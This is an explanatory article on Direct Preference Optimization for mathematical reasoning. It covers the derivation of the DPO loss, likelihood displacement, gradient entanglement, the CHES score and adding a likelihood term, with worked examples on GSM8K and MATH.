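# Preference optimization for multi-step reasoning: likelihood terms, step-level pairs and process supervision

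## Reasoning chains, answer checking and the DPO loss

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, teaching it to favor the response marked as better over the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind, and developers use it widely for chat assistants. On mathematics and other multi-step reasoning tasks, it often improves accuracy only slightly and sometimes lowers it. Researchers have mainly tried to fix this by adding a term to the training loss or by comparing single reasoning steps instead of whole solutions.

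A small problem shows what the training data look like. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Suppose a model attempts it twice:

- Solution A: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen. 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. 96 ÷ 16 = 6. The answer is 6.
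- Solution B: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen. 8 × 12 = 80 cookies. 80 ÷ 16 = 5. The answer is 5.

Solution A is right. Solution B slips at its second step, and its third step is a correct division of a wrong number.

A language model writes such text one token at a time, a token being a word, a fragment of a word, a digit or a symbol. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the question and on everything written so far, and the sampling program draws one at random. That is how one model can produce both solutions. The probability of a whole solution is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks quickly: 60 tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.0018. Practitioners therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum,

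$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\pi$ the model. In the 60-token case the sequence log-probability is about −6.3. Solutions A and B have most of their tokens in common, so anything that changes the probability of one is likely to change the other as well.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps leading to the final output. Writing these steps before the answer improves accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give the answer directly, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. When Wei and colleagues prompted models to write the reasoning after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning.

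A program can check a final answer without a human judge by finding it in the text and comparing it with a key. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) puts the final answer of every solution in a marked box and uses rules that treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal and accept answers with missing units. Checking answers this way is outcome supervision, which grades only the final answer, whereas process supervision grades every step.

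In arithmetic, a correct final answer is good evidence that the reasoning before it is sound. Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions in which a model had reached the right answer and found sound reasoning in 48 of them; the other two were correct by coincidence. *Self-Explore* (2024) explains that when the answer can be almost any number, faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right one. A correct multiple-choice answer is much weaker evidence, since a blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time.

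### Training on correct solutions only

The simplest way to use a solution is to train the model to imitate it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of given responses. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this objective as the sum above, added up over a dataset. The responses can come from people or from the model itself. The model's own responses need to be filtered, which is easy to do with an answer key.

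*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built a loop on this idea. The model sees a few worked examples and writes a solution to each training problem. The trainer keeps the solutions whose answers match the key, fine-tunes the original model on them, and uses the resulting model to write the next round of solutions. On GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter model reached 10.7%, against 5.8% for the same model trained to state answers directly. Problems the model cannot solve contribute nothing to training. To address this, *STaR* shows the model the correct answer as a hint, then deletes the hint from the training example. This added only 0.6 points on GSM8K.

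Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) draws many samples per problem in a single round. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem, discarded those with wrong answers or faulty calculations, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13-billion version. The 33-billion model did not improve. On average, 89 of its 100 samples per training problem were correct, but these included fewer than three distinct solutions per problem, so they added little new training data.

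Both methods discard wrong solutions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which also covers the reinforcement learning method GRPO, describes this using the weight each solution carries in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. RFT gives a correct solution a weight of 1 and a wrong one a weight of 0, so solution B has no effect on training.

Wrong solutions can be useful training data. They take as much compute to sample as correct ones and make up most of the model's output on hard problems. Many are also near misses. Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong GSM8K solutions and found that 46% were almost correct, with a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. Comparing a near miss with a correct solution helps locate the error in a way that neither solution does alone.

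Imitating correct solutions can also make wrong ones more likely. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-chat on correct solutions only, and the probability of wrong solutions to the same problems rose too, staying close to that of the correct ones. This is to be expected, because correct and wrong solutions share much of their text, and training only on correct ones does nothing directly to make the wrong ones less likely.

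### From a reward objective to the DPO loss

DPO uses both members of the pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an objective that was already standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

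Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model, usually taken just before preference training begins. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference.

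This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives the algebra line by line. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ gives a quantity to minimize, and adding and subtracting $\log Z(x)$ turns that quantity into the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution just given, minus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the best model is the reference model reweighted by reward. If a correct solution has reward 1 and a wrong one 0, the odds of a correct solution rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$.

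The formula is hard to use directly. The normalizer $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to give the reward in terms of the optimal model,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

and then brought in the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. That model puts the probability that a judge picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it.

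What remains involves only probabilities that a computer can evaluate. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and every response has an implicit reward: $\beta$ times the log of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model,

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response $y_w$ minus that of the rejected response $y_l$. Maximizing the likelihood of the recorded preferences then means minimizing the DPO loss, which for one pair is simply $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$:

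$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr).$$

DPO training needs no separate reward model and no new samples. For reasoning tasks, the answer key can replace the human judge, so Solution A becomes the chosen response and Solution B the rejected one.

### The loss in numbers

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives Solution A a log-probability of −20 and Solution B −18, so the wrong solution starts out likelier. Before the first update, the trained model is identical to the reference, so both implicit rewards and the margin are zero, and the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Every DPO run that starts from its reference model has this initial loss, regardless of the two solutions' probabilities, because the margin measures change from the reference rather than which solution is currently likelier.

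Suppose training then moves A to −18 and B to −26. The implicit reward is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for A and 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8 for B, so the margin is 1.0 and the loss drops to $-\ln \sigma(1) = 0.313$. The updates shrink too, because each pair's gradient carries a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, as Rafailov and colleagues show. This weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 here, so pairs that the model already orders well count for less. The weight never reaches zero at a finite margin, so some pressure to widen the gap always remains.

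The DPO loss depends on the probability of A only relative to that of B, so it also falls when both solutions become less likely, if B's probability drops by a larger factor. This effect is called likelihood displacement.

### The benchmarks and the puzzle

Three benchmarks recur in this research. GSM8K has about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded in five levels of difficulty. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC-Challenge, a set of 2,590 multiple-choice school science questions that a simple text-search program and a simple word-association program both got wrong.

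GSM8K and MATH no longer measure the frontier, but they can still show whether one loss beats another on a weaker model. The comparisons below use them only to compare training methods applied to the same model. According to HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, and leading models passed 90% on MATH in 2024. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked 158 benchmarks by how well they still separate models, how much headroom they have left and how widely their scores are reported for capable models; GSM8K came 140th. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no score is reported for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH.

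DPO became known for its results on tasks other than multi-step reasoning. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on the sentiment of film reviews, summaries of forum posts and single-turn dialogue. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for the reinforcement learning method PPO. Lambert records that later chat models such as Zephyr-β, Tülu 2 and Llama 3 Instruct were all trained with DPO or a variant.

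Pang and colleagues surveyed methods that apply preference optimization in repeated rounds and found that they did well on general instruction following but made only moderate gains or got worse on standard reasoning tasks. In their own baseline experiments, Llama-2-70B-chat solved 55.6% of GSM8K test problems before any further training. DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions raised that to 61.8%. SFT on the dataset's human-written solutions reached 63.5%, and SFT on the chosen solutions from the DPO pairs, equivalent to one round of STaR, reached 65.2%. Running DPO after SFT on the chosen solutions lowered accuracy to 60.3%, undoing part of the gain from SFT.

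These results are for one model, and each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points because the GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems. The order of DPO and plain SFT could well be due to chance. DPO's lack of any advantage is harder to explain, since it had every correct solution that the STaR baseline had, each paired with a wrong one.

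## Why DPO can make correct solutions less likely

One possible reason for DPO's weak results is likelihood displacement, which makes correct solutions less likely along with wrong ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and Pang and colleagues saw it on GSM8K.

The DPO loss can fall even as the chosen solution becomes less likely. Suppose a model gives the chosen and the rejected solution a probability of 0.30 each, leaving 0.40 for all other responses. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ then lowers the chosen solution to 0.20 and the rejected one to 0.02. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.041 and 0.1 × ln(0.02/0.30) = −0.271, so the margin is 0.230 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585. The chosen solution has lost a third of its probability, and the probability of other responses has risen from 0.40 to 0.78.

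The loss would be the same if the chosen solution had risen to 0.60 and the rejected one had fallen to 0.06. The two solutions started out equally likely, so only their final ratio matters, and it is ten to one in both cases. Which outcome occurs depends on how the model's parameters link the two solutions.

### Gradient entanglement

Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and $g_l$ for that of the rejected response. Each is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of its response fastest. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

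$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,(g_w - g_l).$$

A training step therefore moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what one small step of size $\eta$ does to each response:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right),$$

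where $C = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is positive. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when the parameter changes that make one response likelier also make the other likelier. If it exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen response loses probability. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

If $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and the inner product is 5, the chosen log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4, in units of $C$. The margin grows by 3, but both responses become less likely. If the two norms were swapped, both would become more likely. The chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, only when the inner product is smaller than both squared norms. Yuan and colleagues found in experiments on summaries of forum posts that the rejected gradient often had the larger norm and that DPO lowered both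 log-probabilities.

Two solutions to one problem are likely to have a large inner product because they share so much text. In the cookie problem, Solutions A and B are identical up to "8 × 12 =", where A continues with 96 and B with 80. After that they share "cookies" and "÷ 16 =". Yuan and colleagues analyzed a simplified model of such pairs, with two responses that differ in a single token somewhere in the middle:

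- Before the differing token, the two gradients cancel and nothing changes.
- At the differing token, the chosen response gains probability.
- After the differing token, the chosen response loses probability at each shared token.

The shared ending becomes less likely because the model gives its tokens higher probabilities after the correct number than after the wrong one. Suppose a shared token has a probability of 0.95 after the correct number and 0.80 after the wrong one. The chosen half of the loss pushes the token's score up by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the rejected half pushes it down by 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. If the same parameters produce both scores, the net push is downward. The longer the shared ending, the more these small decreases add up. The result assumes that the shared text is more likely after the chosen token than after the rejected one. If it is equally likely after both, as "÷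 16 =" may be, the two pushes cancel.

Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. Training made the chosen response more likely when the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". It made the chosen response less likely when both ended in "sentiment", and the drop was larger when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those of some shared words were almost parallel.

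*ChainPrune* (2026) applies this account to reasoning. It studies pairs in which the chosen solution is a shorter version of the rejected one, and attributes the loss of reasoning performance under DPO to gradient entanglement. In one pair, both solutions to an exponential equation rewrite 9 as a power of 3, apply the same exponent rule and solve the same quadratic.

### Displacement with a single token

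Displacement can also occur without shared text. Razin and colleagues produced it with responses one token long. Each prompt contained a statement, and the response indicated whether the model agreed with it. After a short round of SFT, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated the experiment with ten different prompts.

Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" on average from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point. This did little harm, because the tokens that gained most were other forms of the same word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. Other pairs did more harm because probability moved to words with different meanings. Preferring "Sure" over "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No", "Never" and "Maybe" gained. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No"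 fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose.

Their explanation starts from how a model scores tokens. The network turns all the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, its unembedding $W$, and its score is the inner product of $W$ and $h$. For a single-token pair, DPO moves $h$ along $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so the tokens whose vectors point most nearly in that direction gain most. The chosen log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

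$$\langle W_{y_w}, W_{y_l}\rangle + \sum_{z \neq y_w, y_l} \pi(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z,\, W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

"No" and "Never" have similar meanings, and subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes much of what they share. The difference can point toward unrelated words, or even toward "Yes".

Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a single chosen token gains probability. Their proof assumes that training changes only the last layer and leaves the hidden embedding $h$ fixed, whereas real training changes both. This assumption rules out the movement of $h$ that causes displacement in Razin and colleagues' analysis.

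### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues reduce their effect to one number per pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\; \sum_{k'} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}} \Big\|^2 .$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen response. The score sums the embeddings of each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. It has the same form as the entanglement condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. Computing it takes only one pass through the model for each response and no training. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood.

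To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two general preference datasets, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each set. In all the main experiments, the higher a set's score, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell. Training on the lowest-scoring sets made the chosen responses more likely. Edit distance, which the DPO-Positive paper had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the drops in likelihood.

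They then looked at a case where displacement does harm. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labeled refusals as preferred over compliance, and trained the model with DPO. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to make the model refuse. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favor another, much as with "Never" and "No".

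Adding an SFT term to the loss, computed on the chosen response, prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also worked, and it raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. It is hard to attribute this advantage to reduced displacement alone, because filtering also changes the mix of training pairs. The low-scoring pairs more often contain one refusal and one harmful answer, which is the contrast the model was supposed to learn.

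None of these experiments used mathematics problems. Pairs built with an answer key always contain one correct and one incorrect solution, so they have no equivalent of the refusal-refusal pair. But the two solutions share far more text than a refusal and a harmful answer would. Whether CHES filtering helps on such pairs is an open question.

### Where the probability goes

If the chosen and the rejected response both become less likely, something else must become likelier. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied this by following how one training step changes the probability of responses outside the training data. They write the change as a product of three factors,

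$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A\, K\, G.$$

$G$ is the push the loss applies to the training example. $K$ measures how similar the training example and the observed text are to the model, which determines how much of the push carries over from one to the other. $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability and depends only on the current probabilities.

Under SFT, $G$ raises the probability of the training response and, at first, of similar responses. DPO adds a downward push on the rejected response, which can also make other tokens less likely. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, one gradient step of size 1 that pushes down only the last changes them to 0.71, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.01. The two middle tokens also lose probability, and all the lost probability goes to the most likely token. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.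 It is stronger when the rejected token is already unlikely and when the model already gives its most likely token a high probability.

They tested this on two chat datasets with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less likely, including rephrasings of the chosen one, except the sequence made of the model's top-ranked token at each position of the chosen response. That sequence's log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than the chosen response's had risen during SFT.

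Their remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. Before DPO, this model lost slightly more often than it won against a standard one, with ChatGPT as judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons, or 60% with Claude as judge. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why rejected responses sampled from the model itself cause less squeezing, since they are already likely under the model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where errors grow fastest when training lowers a response's likelihood.

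The squeezing result covers only a downward push. DPO also pushes the chosen response up at the same time, and for single-token responses with freely adjustable scores, the side effects of the two pushes cancel exactly. In longer responses the two pushes act after different prefixes, so the cancellation is only partial. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, warn against using a one-step analysis to explain a whole training run. They measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether each half of the loss was pushing toward the answers the model gave at the end of DPO. On new prompts from the training distribution, most of the push toward those answers came from the chosen half, and the rejected half showed no clear push toward them. On prompts from a different dataset, the rejected half pushed toward the final answers, but only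 late in training.

### Is some fall built into the loss?

Some theorists argue that chosen responses are bound to lose probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts one version of the argument. If the chosen responses are typical samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right),$$

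which can never be positive. Any change to the model then lowers the average, whether the change is good or bad. The argument is weaker for mathematics, where an answer key selects the chosen solutions. The average over all samples must fall, but the correct ones could still rise if the wrong ones fall enough.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues found a different reason in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026). The objective behind DPO penalizes departures from the reference model over every possible response, but they show that penalizing only the responses in the dataset leads to the same DPO loss. Under this narrower penalty, multiplying a response's probability by $t$ adds a term proportional to $t \log t$, which is smallest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$. The optimal model therefore cuts both responses in the pair to at most 37% of their original probability,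 provided that some response outside the pair has at least as much reward. In mathematics, any other correct solution to the problem meets that condition.

The DPO loss does not prevent this outcome, although not every DPO run must end there, since the same loss also fits the original objective. Pipano and colleagues designed an alternative, SquaredPO, whose penalty is smallest when probabilities stay unchanged. It reduced displacement in training on summaries of forum posts, but they describe its overall performance only as competitive with DPO's.

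A related result concerns which response ends up on top. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, start from the fact that the optimal model combines the reference model's preferences with the reward:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

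With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward difference of 1, the reward difference divided by $\beta$ is 10. If the reference model's log-probability for the correct solution is 12 lower than for the wrong one, the optimal model's is still 2 lower, so it prefers the wrong solution. Yang and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough to avoid this. The derivation of the DPO loss does not need that condition, and, as they acknowledge, reinforcement learning from human feedback would prefer the wrong solution here too. Their more useful point is that the DPO loss can fall while the model still ranks the rejected response higher, with or without displacement. They tested their remedy only on chat benchmarks.

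### Harmless and harmful displacement in mathematics

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. For a problem with an answer key, a model's accuracy is the total probability of all correct solutions, not just the chosen one, so displacement lowers accuracy only when probability moves to incorrect solutions.

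In the opening example, the probability of the chosen solution fell by 0.10 and that of other responses rose by 0.38. Accuracy falls only if less than about a quarter of that increase (0.10 out of 0.38) goes to other correct solutions. If half of it does, accuracy rises by 0.09, even though the log-probability of the chosen solution falls.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that displacement is especially risky in mathematics because few responses are correct, so probability that leaves a correct solution is likely to move to a wrong one. But a correct solution has many paraphrases, and some of the probability could move to those instead. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a training step on one pair also raised the probability of lightly edited versions of the chosen response.

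Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *3D-Properties*. They trained models on MATH problems and recorded both accuracy and log-probabilities. The title refers to three tendencies they attribute to DPO: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing that response, and probability disperses to unseen responses. They base their argument on the gradient with respect to the responses' probabilities. This gradient is larger for the rejected response than for the chosen one by a factor of $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$, which is 10 at the end of the opening example and grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

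Part of this imbalance comes from the choice of units, because the two halves of the loss always have equal weight in log-probabilities, as the gradient formula above shows. Yan and colleagues also find gradients of similar scale when they repeat the calculation for single tokens. They did observe the predicted pattern in a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses first gained probability and then lost it to responses that never appeared in training.

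For the mathematics experiments, Yan and colleagues built 5,826 preference pairs in four ways. The chosen solutions came from the language model Baichuan2-33B or the MATH dataset, and the rejected ones from Baichuan2-33B or a smaller Qwen model. GPT-4 graded solutions to 2,000 test problems and gave full marks only when both the answer and the reasoning were correct. The results below are for Baichuan2-13B, whose outputs they treat as similar to those of the 33B model. Before DPO, the 13B model earned full marks on 6.0% of the problems.

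| Chosen solutions from | Rejected solutions from | Chosen log-probability per token | Rejected log-probability per token | Full marks after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.050 | −0.059 | 7.9% |
| MATH dataset | Baichuan2-33B | +0.051 | −0.306 | 4.8% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 4.3% |
| MATH dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 3.2% |

*The log-probability columns show the change during training.*

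Displacement occurred only in the first row, which was also the only row where the model improved. In the other three, the chosen solutions became more likely and the model got worse. A fall of 0.05 per token would make a particular 200-token solution about 22,000 times less likely, yet the model produced more fully correct work than before.

Yan and colleagues credit the first row's success to the slow decline in the log-probability of its rejected solutions. The other rows do not fit that explanation well, since the last has the second-slowest decline and the lowest score. The origin of the solutions may matter more than either log-probability. With the larger Baichuan2-33B, the log-probability of the chosen solutions again fell only when both solutions came from the model, and the drop was slight. All four versions scored between 28.2% and 29.9%, up from 25.7%, with differences among them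 small enough to be chance.

These results show that displacement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. They do not show that it is harmless, because the four datasets differ in much more than their effect on the chosen solutions. A cleaner test keeps the pairs fixed and changes only the loss. Yan and colleagues tried this by reducing the weight on the rejected solution, and the larger model's score on MATH barely changed, from 29.9% to 30.1%. Similarly, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a broader comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple tests, though such variants have many different aims.

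The refusal experiments are stronger evidence that displacement can do damage, because adding an SFT term prevented the drop without changing the pairs. The corresponding test for mathematics is to add a likelihood term to DPO, train on the same correct and incorrect solutions, and see whether accuracy recovers.

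## Adding a likelihood term to the preference loss

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two solutions, so it can fall without the correct one becoming more likely. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that this makes DPO a poor fit for reasoning. In creative writing it may be enough for one response to be better than another, but in mathematics the model has to produce the right answer. In the paper's DPO runs, the implicit reward of chosen responses no longer grew steadily late in training, while the reward of rejected responses fell sharply. A common remedy is to add a second loss on the chosen response alone.

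### The combined loss

The second loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen response, which is the quantity that SFT minimizes. Pang and colleagues combine the two like this:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the NLL term.

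In the earlier example, the chosen and rejected responses both started at a probability of 0.30, and the DPO loss fell from 0.693 to 0.585 when they dropped to 0.20 and 0.02. Suppose each response is a single token and $\alpha = 1$. The NLL of the chosen response rises from −ln 0.30 = 1.204 to −ln 0.20 = 1.609, so the total loss rises from 1.897 to 2.194. If the probabilities move to 0.60 and 0.06 instead, the DPO loss is again 0.585, but the total falls to 1.096.

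The gradient shows how the term works during training:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\left(\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin}) + \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\right) g_w \;+\; \beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\, g_l.$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so the first part raises the chosen response and the second lowers the rejected one. In plain DPO the two parts have equal weight, and the NLL term adds weight to the chosen side only. The ratio of the two weights is

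$$R = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|\,\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})}.$$

For a small step, the chosen response gains probability if $R\,\|g_w\|^2 > \langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, and the rejected one loses probability if $R\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle < \|g_l\|^2$. In the earlier case with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, plain DPO lowered the probability of both responses. Now the chosen response's probability rises and the rejected one's falls if $R$ lies between 1.25 and 1.8. Below that range both still fall, and above it both rise, as they do under SFT.

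$R$ grows with the margin, because $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ shrinks and the DPO part fades while the weight of the NLL term stays the same. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a 200-token solution, $R$ is 1.1 at the start, 2 at a margin of 2.9 and 8.5 at a margin of 5, so training gradually turns into SFT on the chosen solutions. If SFT begins to raise the likelihood of wrong solutions too and the margin shrinks, the DPO part regains weight, which provides some self-correction. The NLL gradient fades only as the model gives every token of the chosen solution a probability close to 1, which amounts to memorizing it.

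### The size of α and the division by length

Pang and colleagues divide the NLL term by the length of the solution but leave the DPO term undivided, which makes the NLL term much weaker than the one-token example suggests. When the probability fell from 0.30 to 0.20 in that example, the NLL rose by 0.405, while the DPO loss fell by only 0.108. For a 200-token solution with the same total probabilities, the NLL term would rise by only 0.002, so the change would again lower the combined loss. At $\alpha = 1$, the NLL term outweighs the drop in DPO loss from this change only for responses of up to three tokens.

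Even so, in Pang and colleagues' GSM8K runs, the log-probability of chosen solutions fell under plain DPO and rose with the light term. A likely reason is that correct and wrong solutions to the same problem share so much text that the two DPO pushes nearly cancel. If the inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$ by only a few percent, $R = 1.1$ is enough to make the log-probability rise instead of fall.

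Without dividing the NLL by the number of tokens, long solutions would count for more. If each token has probability 0.9, a 60-token solution has a total NLL of 6.3 and a 200-token solution has 21, though both average 0.105 per token. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, also averaged over tokens in their mathematics experiments to balance short and long responses.

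Published values of $\alpha$ are hard to compare for the same reason. Pang and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 and chose 1. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* uses 0.5, combines the term with a length-normalized form of DPO, and sets $\beta$ to 0.5. If both parts are averages per token, $R$ starts at 3, so the term is far stronger than Pang and colleagues' version despite the smaller $\alpha$.

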